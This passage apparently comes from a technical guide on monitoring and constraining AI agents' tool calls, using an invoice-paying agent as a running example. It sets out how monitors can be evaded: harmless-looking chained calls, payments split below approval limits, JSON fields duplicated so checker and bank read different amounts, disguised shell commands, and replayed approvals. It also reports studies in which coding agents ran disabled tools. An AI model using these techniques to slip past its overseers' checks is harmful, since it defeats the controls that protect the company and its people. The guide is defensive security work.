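Before the agent starts work, a separate language model drafts a set of permissions from the user's request and a reviewed description of the tools. It sees no outside content. Each permission covers one tool and one kind of effect, usually for a limited number of uses, and it puts every argument under one of three conditions:

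- **Attested:** the argument must equal an exact value from the user's request or from a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the argument must appear in a stated field of a result that a stated tool returned during this session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because it carries no authority.

Ordinary software then checks each call against the permissions. If a legitimate step needs a permission missing from the draft, another isolated model reviews the request and may grant it.

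For the invoice agent, the account number would have to come from a vendor lookup. That condition is not enough, because an agent that looks up two vendors in one session has two account numbers that satisfy it. The company also needs to tie the account to the vendor on the invoice. ToolFence can enforce such links. In one of its examples, it rejects a verification code from one order when the agent presents it for another.

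The conditions on arguments provided much of the protection in the researchers' tests. With an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks in one benchmark succeeded against the full system. Removing the conditions raised this to 24.0% and barely increased the number of tasks the agent completed. In another test, five unauthorised calls got through with every restriction in place. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking the source of a value can't help when the deception happened before the value reached a trusted source. The invoice company is exposed to the same problem if suppliers can edit their own bank details in the vendor records.

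The monitor has to check the amount separately, against something the supplier didn't write, such as the company's purchase order. The adversary also writes the invoices, so requiring the payment to match the invoice would let a dishonest supplier set the price.

Applying the same questions to all five tools fills in the "choose" column.

| Tool | Arguments that carry authority | What the monitor can compare them with | Harm that remains |
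|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Invoice number | The invoices in today's task | A permitted invoice may contain confidential prices |
| Look up vendors | Vendor's name | The vendor on the invoice in hand | A forged invoice may name a real vendor |
| Request approval | Payee, amount | The vendor record and purchase order | The description may mislead the approver |
| Pay | Payee, amount, invoice number | The vendor record, purchase order and list of unpaid invoices | The vendor record may hold a false account number |
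| Send email | Recipient | The contact address in the vendor record | A permitted recipient may receive harmful text |

### Harmless calls that add up

A series of calls can do harm even when each call would pass inspection by itself. Li, He and colleagues (2025) built such series automatically in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining). In one of their chains, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the uncompressed original as a duplicate, and finally to delete old archives to free up space. Each request sounds like housekeeping, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

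The researchers divided the work among several language models:

1. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls whose harm appeared only at the last call.
2. Another ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired the ones that failed.
3. Another wrote an innocent-looking user message to lead up to each of the earlier calls. The messages, calls and results became a ready-made conversation history.
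4. Another continued the conversation with the agent under test and had up to three messages to obtain the final call.

This produced 483 chains. Seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-4.1 (93.4%), made the final call in more than 90% of cases. Magistral Small did so in 77.8%. On the 390 chains from the more complex environments, asking for the final action in a single message succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for STAC. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each call reduced the attacks' success on the first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third message success had risen to 86.7%.

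The success rates are weak evidence about current models, which have since replaced the ones in the study. The agents also never chose the earlier calls, which were already in the conversation history, and GPT-4.1 both planned the chains and judged the results. The success rate doesn't matter for a list based on an adversarial executor, because such an agent would make every call in the chain. The study is more useful for showing that ordinary sets of tools contain hundreds of these chains, and the researchers confirmed in simulation that the calls run.

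ToolFence's weakest results also came from attacks spread over many steps. It reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that an attacker can scatter instructions across several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model may then grant an overly broad permission.

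### Splitting a payment

For the invoice company, the simplest harmful series repeats one call. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an invoice for 4,800. A single payment would exceed the approval limit of 1,000, so a person would see it. The agent instead sends five payments of 960, which bring the day's total to 4,800, still below the daily cap of 5,000. The supplier receives the full amount without anyone approving it. ScopeGate's limit on amounts wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to each call separately.

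The company could require every payment to equal the full amount of its invoice. That would stop this version of the attack, but it would also block legitimate part-payments. The supplier could still get around the rule by sending five invoices for 960 each, because every payment would match its invoice.

A better rule would apply the approval limit to the total paid to the same vendor over, say, 30 days. The second payment would bring the total to 1,920, so it would need approval regardless of its invoice number. This rule would create extra work, because an honest supplier that bills 300 a week would need a person's approval from the fourth invoice on. An adversary who controls several entries in the vendor records could still spread the money among them, up to the daily cap, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the company controls who becomes a vendor.

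### Finding the series worth worrying about

An analyst can find many harmful series of calls without listing them one by one, by tracing how the things the company wants to protect could reach an outsider. Private data enters the invoice agent's text through the invoice reader and the vendor lookup. It can leave in an email, which can carry any amount of text, or in a payment, which can carry a little information encoded in the amount. An adversarial executor can copy anything it has read into anything it sends, so the analyst has four paths to examine, one from each source to each exit, whatever calls come between.

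An agent can also move money out through small payments that need no approval, a large payment that it has described falsely to the approver, or the emailed request for a manual transfer.

Rules written for individual tools miss other tools that can produce the same effect. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) inventories one coding agent's tools. For five of ten kinds of effect, the agent could still produce the effect through its command line after every tool named for it was removed. One inventory by one author can't establish how common this is, but any agent with a command line has a general-purpose substitute for many of its other tools.

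Grouping tools by effect makes the substitutes visible.

| Effect | How the invoice agent can produce it |
|---|---|
| Money leaves the company | Pay; email a clerk to request a transfer |
| Private data reaches an outsider | Send email; pay, using the amount as a code |
| A company record becomes wrong | Pay under the wrong invoice number; email a colleague to request a change to a vendor record |
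| A person believes something false | Request approval; send email; write the closing report |

A policy can then apply one rule to a whole row. Under the rule in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a call is acceptable only if every effect the tool can have is on the allowed list and none is on the forbidden list. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) adds that a rule about effects can stay the same when the tools change, for instance from a calendar to a shop. The company should label each tool's effects itself, since the maker of a malicious tool would label it harmless.

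Tracing paths to outsiders misses some harmful series of calls, such as the STAC chain that destroyed a document without sending anything to anyone. To find these, the analyst has to list what the company must not lose and ask which tools could delete, overwrite or hide it.

### Calls that never come

Omitted safety steps may be a larger problem than forbidden actions, at least for agents that write software. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined runs in which an agent's code worked but failed safety tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of all runs with working code left out a necessary safety step, while 30.00% included a forbidden action. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 45.60% and 33.52%. A language model sorted the failures into these two categories, so the exact split is uncertain. In one case, an agent added a "remember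 me" option to a login page but no check for expired sessions, so old logins kept working.

A reference monitor makes a decision only when a call arrives, so it can't force the agent to make a call or detect that one is missing. If the agent is supposed to make a payment, even a full record of its calls at noon can't show that it has failed to do so, because it might still pay at one o'clock. The record shows an omission only once a deadline has passed, which can be a set time or another call that depends on the missing one.

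| Omission | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Skip one supplier's invoice | Comparing the invoices read with the mail server's list of invoices received |
| Pay without looking up the vendor | Making the lookup a condition of payment |
| Avoid asking for approval by splitting a payment | A running total for each vendor |
| Leave a due invoice unpaid | An alarm shortly before the due date |
| Fail to pass on a warning | A direct message to a person from the component that raised the warning |

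**Required steps** work when the agent is trying to do something that comes later. If the pay tool refuses any payment without a vendor lookup, an agent that skips the lookup can't pay. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies this idea to agents that change plans after a tool fails. Its system, ARGUS, takes the required conditions from a company-controlled contract and checks them before any real effect occurs. The same conditions apply if the agent switches tools. But a required lookup proves only that the agent received the vendor's record, and an adversarial executor would ignore the contents. It is safer for the pay tool to compare the account numbers itself.

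**Deadlines** are necessary when no later call depends on the missing one, as with an unpaid invoice. A scheduled program, separate from the agent, can compare the invoices received with the payments made and alert a person while there is still time to pay. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a similar calculation for assistants in cars. The system identifies the actions that its rules require in the current state and that the agent has neither taken nor planned.

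This calculation needs a list of duties that the agent can't edit. If the invoice agent registers incoming invoices itself, an invoice that it never registers will never be flagged as overdue. The scheduled program can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures in a working agent system. The largest class, with eight incidents, consisted mainly of steps that never happened. One scheduled job failed to run and left no log, so a search for errors could not have found the failure. An alarm therefore has to go off when an expected success message is missing, rather than when an error message appears.

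Warnings are harder to protect. When the company's own software suspects a duplicate invoice, it can alert the bookkeeper without relying on the agent. But a supplier might warn in an invoice that criminals have been sending false bank details in its name. No fixed rule catches every such warning, so a person or another model has to read the invoice too. Other models are unreliable at comparable work. Feng and colleagues asked 14 models to list the safety steps missing from records of coding agents' work, and the best found 48.97% of the missing steps. A model the researchers trained for the task found 57.52%.

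Any system for catching omissions also needs a way to record legitimate exceptions, such as a disputed invoice that a company has good reason not to pay. If the agent can mark invoices as disputed, it can suppress the alert for any invoice it leaves unpaid. A person should confirm the exception with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the agent.

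## Malformed inputs

Every harmful call described so far has been well formed. An agent can also send messages that the company's software wasn't designed to handle, such as a payment with no payee or a vendor's name that contains a database command. An adversarial executor chooses every character it writes, so the tool runtime, the reference monitor and the services behind them should treat its messages like untrusted data from the internet.

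Malformed inputs come in four kinds, and each needs its own defence.

| Kind | Example from the invoice agent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Schema violation | A payment with no payee | Refuse any message that doesn't match the schema |
| Out-of-range value | A payment of −900 | Set limits on each value |
| Parser disagreement | A payment with two different amounts | Let one program read the message and pass its reading on |
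| Data run as a command | A vendor's name that the database treats as an instruction | Send data and commands separately |

### Wrong shape and wrong range

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the type of each. For the pay tool, it might require a payee (text), an amount (a number) and an invoice number (text). Ordinary software can check a message against a schema, so schema violations are the easiest malformed inputs to stop, as long as some component runs the check.

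One of the simplest rules for a tool call is that it must name a tool the agent is allowed to use. This rule can be enforced by the model provider's interface, which turns the model's text into a structured call, or by the agent's own software, which runs the call. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied eight widely used coding agents by watching the messages they exchanged and by reading or reverse-engineering their code. In its tests, the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok rejected calls to tools that weren't on the list, but Anthropic's did not. No standard makes either side responsible for the check, so agent software that leaves it to the provider may have no check at all.

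Two of the eight agents ran tools that their users had disabled. One of them wrote files in its read-only mode. That agent used its own text format for tool calls, so the provider's check didn't apply, and it had no check of its own. The invoice company should make this comparison in its own monitor, just before the tool runs, so that the check still works if the model changes.

A schema can also contain a field that should not exist. In the same agent, the model filled in a field on each command that indicated whether the user had to approve that command. A message that marked a command as not needing approval matched the schema. Similarly, the pay tool should have no "approved" field for the invoice agent to fill in, because the approval service already holds that information.

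A value can have the right type and still make no sense. If the monitor adds every amount to the day's total, a payment of −900 lowers the total and makes room for another 900, even if the bank later rejects the negative payment. Many schema languages can express a minimum and a maximum, but somebody has to choose them. For the pay tool, the minimum could be one cent and the maximum the daily cap of 5,000, since no larger payment could be valid. A value inside the range may still be unauthorised, like the 950 that went to a stranger.

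### Two programs that read different amounts

Many agents send tool calls in JSON, a text format in which each piece of data follows its name. A program called a parser turns this text into values that other software can use. The monitor and the bank service (the company's link to its bank) may have different parsers, which creates a way around the monitor:

1. The agent writes a payment request that contains the amount field twice. The first amount is 900 and the second is 9,000.
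2. The monitor's parser keeps the first amount. The monitor compares 900 with the approval limit of 1,000, allows the payment and adds 900 to the day's total.
3. The tool runtime forwards the agent's original text to the bank service.
4. The bank service's parser keeps the last amount, and 9,000 leaves the account.

This defeats the daily cap as well as the approval limit, even though each program applies its rules correctly to the number it reads. After five such payments, the monitor's total is 4,500, below the cap of 5,000, but the company has paid 45,000.

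*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) recommends that the names in an object be unique but doesn't require it, and warns that software receiving repeated names behaves unpredictably. Many parsers return only the last value, some return an error, and others return every value and leave the calling program to choose. A second JSON standard, ECMA-404, doesn't require unique names at all. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), a reader reported this as a contradiction in October 2025, and the reviewers rejected the report a day later.

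Parsers can disagree about more than repeated names. Bray also lets them limit the size and precision of numbers and accept text that isn't valid JSON. If text contains half of a two-part character, programs can measure its length differently or crash.

Disagreements between parsers are common. The security company Bishop Fox tested 49 JSON parsers, and PortSwigger reports that every programming language in the survey had at least one parser with potentially risky behaviour. Bishop Fox partly blames the JSON standard's open-ended guidance on repeated names and numbers, since most parser users don't know about its warnings. *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, a poster by Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), reports discrepancies an attacker could exploit in 59.7% of the parser pairs tested. This figure is weak evidence of how often a company uses one parser in such a pair to check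 a message and the other to act on it.

Bishop Fox's lead researcher points out that these behaviours, apart from crashes, do no harm when only one parser is involved, so nobody classifies them as vulnerabilities in that parser. A company that relies on security advisories may never hear about them.

An advisory doesn't always lead to a lasting fix, either. The Model Context Protocol's Go library originally used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores capitalization in field names, although the protocol requires exact names, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* explains. OSV's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) rates the flaw high severity. In version 1.3.1, the maintainers switched to another parser, which introduced a similar flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* describes how the new parser treated a name ending in an invisible character as the same name without it, and kept the last value when both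 appeared. A policy layer looking for the exact name could miss the field that the library would act on.

Stricter parsers help. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) shows that Go's older JSON parser keeps the last of several repeated values and ignores letter case by default, while its newer version does neither. But a company would have to compare its parsers again whenever it updated any program that reads the agent's messages, so a design that works even when parsers interpret the same message differently is more reliable.

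### One reading, passed on

The solution is to have one program parse the agent's text and to give every later program the parsed result. This is easier with a canonical form, a set of rules that gives the same data the same text every time. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* defines one for digital signatures, which fail if even a space changes. The scheme forbids repeated field names, removes the spaces between items, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one fixed way, so 900, 900.0 and 9e2 all become 900.

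The invoice company could use it as follows:

1. The monitor parses the agent's text and refuses it if any name appears twice.
2. The monitor refuses any message with a field that isn't in the schema.
3. The monitor checks the values against the payment policy.
4. The monitor writes a new message in canonical form, containing only the values it checked, and signs it.
5. The bank service acts only on messages with the monitor's signature. No component forwards the agent's original text.

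The request with two amounts fails at step 1. If a fault in the monitor's parser silently dropped the second amount, the new message would still contain only the 900 that the monitor had checked, and the company would pay 900. Most of the protection therefore comes from passing on the monitor's own message. The canonical form makes it possible to sign that message and later show that two records describe the same payment.

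Step 2 matters because a canonical form doesn't remove every ambiguity. "Amount" and "amount" are different names under these rules, so a canonical message could contain both, and a parser that ignores letter case could confuse them. Rundgren and colleagues build on the stricter version of JSON that Bray (2015) defines in *The I-JSON Message Format*. Bray recommends that programs ignore fields they don't recognise, so that a protocol can gain features without breaking old software. That is risky for a monitor that forwards the original text. If the monitor ignores a currency field that the bank service uses, the service could send a payment of 900 in a more valuable currency. Refusing unknown fields avoids this, but the monitor then needs an update whenever a tool gains a field.

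Many parsers store numbers in a format that can't hold every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly, so an account number ending in 993 could become one ending in 992, which may belong to somebody else. Bray recommends sending such numbers as text, as do Rundgren and colleagues. The canonical form also leaves characters unchanged, and Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, has two ways of writing "é", so two vendor names can look identical on the screen but count as different in the database.

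The approver also reads the message. A person in London would read the text "9.000" as nine, while software with German settings would parse it as nine thousand. The approval screen should show the payee and amount from the monitor's message and keep the agent's own description clearly separate.

### Data that becomes a command

The vendor lookup takes a name and searches the company's database for it. If the tool builds its search by pasting the name into a database command, a name containing the database's punctuation can end the data early, and the database will treat the rest as an instruction. A schema check wouldn't catch this, because the name is text, as the schema requires. The fault is in the code that mixes the name with the command, and it can occur even if every program agrees on which characters the name contains.

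Removing suspicious characters is an unreliable fix, partly because some have legitimate uses, like the apostrophe in O'Brien. A parameterised query works better. The tool sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the name, then sends the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as instructions.

Other tools can have the same fault. An email program may treat a line break in the address field as the start of a new recipient, and an invoice reader that opens files by name may treat an invoice number as a path to a different file. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the agent project's own threat model, rates the remaining risk from manipulated tool arguments as high because the protection relies on a person to judge which dangerous commands to approve. It recommends validating arguments and using parameterised calls.

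### Why a shell is harder to check

A parameterised call works only when the tool has a fixed command and the agent supplies the data. Most coding agents have a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. A shell doesn't separate the command from the data in this way, because the agent writes the whole command.

The pay tool is much easier to check than a shell command. It has three fields, and the company's own code determines what each does. The monitor can predict a call's effect from those fields and from records it can read, so it can refuse every payment over a limit. A shell command is a small program that can build part of itself while it runs, start other programs, or read a file whose contents determine what happens next. No checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will delete a file. A checker can still be safe if it refuses everything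 it can't analyze, but it will then refuse a lot of useful work.

Commercial coding agents have struggled with much simpler problems. Lee and colleagues tested how the eight agents handled the special characters that let one line contain several commands.

| How the agent handled special characters | Agents |
|---|---|
| Asked the user whenever one appeared | 2 |
| Checked for some and missed others | 4 |
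| Didn't check | 2 |

Another fault was in how one agent checked commands against a list of those that could run without approval. The agent searched for a listed command anywhere in the line, even in a comment that the shell would ignore, so an unlisted command could run without approval if the line also contained a listed one.

The researchers combined faults like these to run commands of their choice on five agents and extract data from anywhere on the user's machine through four, all without the user's approval. They reported the problems to the vendors, who considered some of them intended behaviour. The agents have probably changed since 2025, so the counts are a poor guide to current products, but the types of fault are more useful to someone testing a new one.

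Yang's AgentTrust judges an agent's commands before they run and tries to detect disguised ones. Its normaliser rewrites the command's text in nine ways, such as replacing variables with their values, decoding characters written as numeric codes and rejoining words split by quotation marks. It never runs any part of the command, since that could cause the harm it is trying to prevent. The system then judges the original and every rewritten version, and keeps the most severe verdict. Adding another kind of rewriting can therefore reveal more dangers without hiding any, which is a good property for any checker of this type.

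Yang measured the normaliser's contribution by switching it off. The test had 630 scenarios, including 344 dangerous commands and about 95 disguised ones.

| Set-up | Dangerous commands it failed to block | Safe commands it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.2% | 0% |
| AgentTrust without the normaliser | 15.7% | Not reported |
| AgentTrust | 6.4% | 2.1% |
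| AgentTrust with a language model as a second judge | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The normaliser reduced missed commands from about 54 to 22. AgentTrust, again with its patched rules, gave the right verdict on about 93% of the disguised commands. In a separate set of 300 scenarios with few disguises, the normaliser made no difference.

These figures are weak evidence of how well AgentTrust would stop an adversarial executor, which needs only one disguise that the nine rewrites don't cover. Yang acknowledges that such disguises exist. When one disguise is wrapped inside another, the normaliser may remove only the outer layer. In one of Yang's examples, AgentTrust gave a disguised deletion command a warning instead of blocking it, and it lets commands with warnings run. By default it also allows any command that matches none of its rules, though a company can change this. The second judge did well in the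 test, but it reads text that the adversary wrote, and Lee and colleagues caution that carefully crafted input can deceive a judging model. OpenClaw's developers rate the risk of disguised commands after normalisation as high.

The invoice agent doesn't need a shell. If a company's agent does need one, the company can replace the most common uses with typed tools, such as a "run the tests" tool that takes no arguments. It can run all other commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. The security claim then depends on the sandbox, so nobody has to work out what a command means. But the limits can be crude. One agent in Lee and colleagues' study could block network access for its commands, which also stopped legitimate connections.

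### Checking each field

If a tool's only input is a text field called "command", checking a call against even a flawless schema reveals almost nothing about what the call will do. Even with narrow fields, a schema can't establish whether the account belongs to the vendor on the invoice, whether the company has already paid, or whether the claims in an email are true. Limiting the length of a field also doesn't stop the agent from using up a budget with thousands of short messages.

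Within those limits, an analyst can go through every field of every tool and settle six points:

1. **Type.** Choose the narrowest type that works. An amount can be a whole number of cents, which removes any confusion over decimal points. An invoice number should be text, because it may start with a zero.
2. **Range.** Write down the smallest and largest valid values, or the list the value has to come from.
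3. **Encoding.** State which characters the field may contain. Plain letters and digits are enough for a vendor reference, but a vendor's name needs accents and apostrophes.
4. **Length.** Set a maximum that every later program can store in full. If a database cuts off the end of a long name, it may turn it into another vendor's.
5. **Parser.** Name the one program that reads the field from the agent's text, and check that all later programs use its output.
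6. **Failure.** Refuse the whole message and leave the payment unmade. Guessing what the agent meant would bring back the problem of two readings.

The failure rule must also cover the monitor itself. A message that crashes the monitor should never reach the bank service. In Yang's system, for example, if the checker has an internal error, the system sends the command for review without running it. The monitor should also log each refusal.

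For the invoice agent, the results might look like this. The monitor parses every field, and any failure stops the call.

| Field | Type and range | Encoding and maximum length | How later programs receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to pay | Whole number of cents, from 1 to 500,000 | Digits only, 6 characters | In the monitor's signed message |
| Payee | A reference from the vendor records | Plain letters and digits, 8 characters | In the monitor's signed message |
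| Invoice number | The company's own number for an invoice it has received | Plain letters and digits, 12 characters | In the monitor's signed message |
| Vendor's name | Text | Letters, spaces and common punctuation, with one way of writing each accented letter; 100 characters | As a separate value in a parameterised query |
| Email recipient | Exactly one address | No spaces or line breaks, 200 characters | As a separate value, never pasted into the message header |
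| Email message | Text | No invisible control characters except line breaks, 5,000 characters | As plain text that the mail program never runs |

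## Replayed and duplicated requests

A payment can have the right payee, the right amount and a valid format and still do harm, because the company has already made it. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 2,400, which is over the invoice agent's approval limit:

1. The agent requests approval. A manager approves one payment of 2,400, and the approval service issues a token, a code that permits one payment.
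2. The agent calls the pay tool with the token and an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and act on it only once.
3. The bank pays the supplier, but its reply gets lost on the way back. The agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent asks the approval service for a token again. The service has marked the first token as spent, but the manager's approval is still on file, so it issues a second token.
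5. The agent calls the pay tool with the second token and a new key. The bank has no record of this key, so it treats the request as a new payment and sends another 2,400.

The manager approved 2,400, but 4,800 has left the account. No check failed, because the agent used each token once and the total is below the daily cap of 5,000. The list of unpaid invoices didn't prevent the duplicate payment either, because this invoice stayed on it when the reply to the first request was lost.

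### Counting authorisations instead of tokens

Replay usually means resending an old message or token, as Dolev and Yao's saboteur can. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a broader failure they call semantic replay, in which a system issues, admits or carries out an authorisation more often than its budget allows, even if every token is fresh. The budget is the number of times the person agreed to the action.

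They define an authorisation as α = (σ, e, b). Here σ is the action, including the user it is for, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The event in which a person confirmed the action is e, and b is the budget. A token is only one representation of α, so spending a token doesn't use up the authorisation unless the issuer keeps a record of α itself. The security goal is to keep three counts within the budget:

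- the number of permissions issued for α, N_issue ≤ b
- the number of permissions admitted for execution, N_admit ≤ b
- the number of resulting effects in the world, N_effect ≤ b

In the 2,400 example, b is 1 and all three counts reach 2. Xu and colleagues list seven ways this can happen, and marking tokens as spent stops only the first.

| Failure | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Old token presented again | The agent sends the first token a second time |
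| Fresh token for the same authorisation | The approval service issues a second token for the 2,400 |
| Several permissions issued at once | Two simultaneous requests create two records for one approval |
| Several payments admitted at once | Two copies of the agent pass the check before either marks the permission as used |
| Use by another principal | The company's travel agent presents a token issued to the invoice agent |
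| One confirmation counted twice | One click by the manager creates two approvals |
| Duplication after a crash | The agent restarts, can't tell whether it paid, and pays again |

### A record that outlives the token

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a database record for each authorisation, which takes over once some other component has decided that the action is allowed. With a budget of one, the record moves through three states:

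1. **Issued.** The database permits only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record.
2. **Prepared.** Before calling the bank, the system changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in a single step that only one request can win. It also computes an idempotency key from the record's number.
3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the system marks the authorisation as used.

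If the reply is lost in the 2,400 example, the record stays at "prepared". The system can then resend the payment, but only with the original key, so a bank that honours the key returns its earlier result without moving more money. An agent that hands the job to a second agent must give up part of its budget, which stops both from spending the same approved money.

One experiment tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, pairing each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and running each combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

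| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent second proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

A system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for every repeated request. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, three published defences that check whether an action is permitted, also allowed every reissued request in 282 test workflows. SUDP, which ties a single-use grant to one exact operation, blocked reuse of the same grant but allowed a new grant each time, while CapLease allowed no duplicates.

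That comparison mostly follows from the designs, since a system that keeps no record of earlier approvals has no basis for refusing a fresh token. The more informative results are the rate at which agents repeat requests and a test in which the researchers killed and restarted the software on 12,000 schedules. CapLease produced no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates appeared when the service ignored it.

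Another version kept the whole record on a server and gave the agent's side only a reference to it. It was equally safe, so the protection comes from the lasting record and doesn't depend on the form of the token.

### Who chooses the key

In the 2,400 example, the identifier for the manager's approval has to stay fixed. The company's ledger should derive the bank's idempotency key from it, so that every attempt to carry out the approval uses the same key. Tokens, sessions and network requests can change between attempts.

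The sender of a request usually chooses its idempotency key. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an expired draft internet standard, define the key as a unique value generated by the client. *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe's documentation, also has the client generate the key and suggests using a random string. This works well when the client wants to avoid paying twice, but an adversarial executor that writes the key can cause a duplicate payment by sending the same request again with a different key.

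The agent can also do harm by reusing an idempotency key. Suppose the company owes a supplier 300 every week and the agent sends this week's payment request with last week's key. If the request is otherwise identical, a service that still stores the key returns last week's success message without making the new payment. Stripe returns an error when the parameters differ from those of the original request, so including the invoice number would reveal the reuse.

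Agents can also mishandle retries without an adversary. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a simulated office where writes sometimes timed out or ran twice. When every tool accepted idempotency keys, agents nearly always used them. In 432 cases, an agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries led to duplicates. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action happened twice.

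Wording can also influence which key an agent uses when it retries a request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that a call had timed out and gave it the correct key, then mentioned a second, useless key. Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In 11 of the remaining 30, it retried with the useless key. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The results suggest that a supplier could cause a double payment by printing a "recovery key" on an invoice, though the study didn't test such an attack.

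Li recommends that the software around the model assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies. The invoice company can do this most simply by leaving the key out of the pay tool's fields. The ledger adds the key after the monitor has checked the payment, and the agent cannot change it.

### Honest failures and provoked ones

A bank receives the same two requests whether the network lost a reply, the agent resent the request after a timeout, or an adversary wanted a second payment. Ordinary software can also cause duplicates without any decision by the model. When Li added a common kind of automatic retry, which resends failed requests before the model receives any report of the failure, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

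An attacker can also make an agent repeat a payment by causing a real crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. Bob runs a receipt service that the agent contacts after paying, and he makes it return a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent's software then restores the agent to a checkpoint, a state saved before the transfer. The agent pays again with a newly generated reference number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total, and he can repeat the crash to get another $500.

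In trials with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, and none of the ten agents without a checkpoint did. The tests were small and used one model, Qwen3-32B. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being easy to manipulate, since Bob never gave it an instruction. The restored agent paid again because it had no memory of the first payment.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let someone reuse an approval. In another of their examples, an employee gets a manager's approval, in the form of a token, to delete one customer's data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and uses the same token to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials when the server checked only the token's signature, but a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Binding the token to one customer, as CapLease does, would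 also have stopped the attack.

### Checking before a retry

A less demanding protection is to look at what happened before trying again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this with a small piece of software wrapped around an agent's tools. A tool call is atomic if its response always reflects what happened. They studied four ways in which real calls fall short of this:

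- The request times out after the service has started or finished the work.
- The work is done, but a check made too soon doesn't show it yet.
- The service does only part of the work.
- Somebody else has changed the data since the agent last read it.

Their wrapper sends each call with an idempotency key. If the response is unclear, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended result exists. It reports success if the result exists, resends the call with the same key if not, and checks again if it can't tell.

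The researchers ran an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times in a simulator, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The faults followed the same random sequence with and without the wrapper.

| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, no wrapper | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
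|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The completion rate for customer activation also rose from 64% to 100% at the high fault level, while the invoice task had little room to improve. These gains are relative to a weak baseline, because the agent without the wrapper was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Two of the six reductions in duplicates, both for customer activation, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

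In a separate test, on customer activation only, an agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs. The full wrapper, which also retries, completed about 72% of tasks and produced duplicates in about 28% of runs. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no support for automatic retries after the check.

Li tried a similar wrapper on four current models. It made almost no difference to the three stronger ones, which already check before they retry. The weakest model did everything exactly once in 62% of runs with the wrapper, up from 59% without it.

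Careful models still fail when a request is delayed. Among the six strongest models in Li's study, 0.5% of runs produced a duplicate when the service had already acted and only the reply was lost. When the original request was still on its way, the figure was 56%. Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this by comparing two situations:

1. In the first, the request for 2,400 has vanished. In the second, the bank will carry it out later. Both look the same to the agent: a timeout, and then a bank statement with no payment.
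2. An agent that always gets the supplier paid must, in the first situation, eventually send the request again.
3. If the delay in the second situation is long enough, the agent has seen exactly the same things by that time, so it sends the request again there too.
4. The bank carries out both requests.

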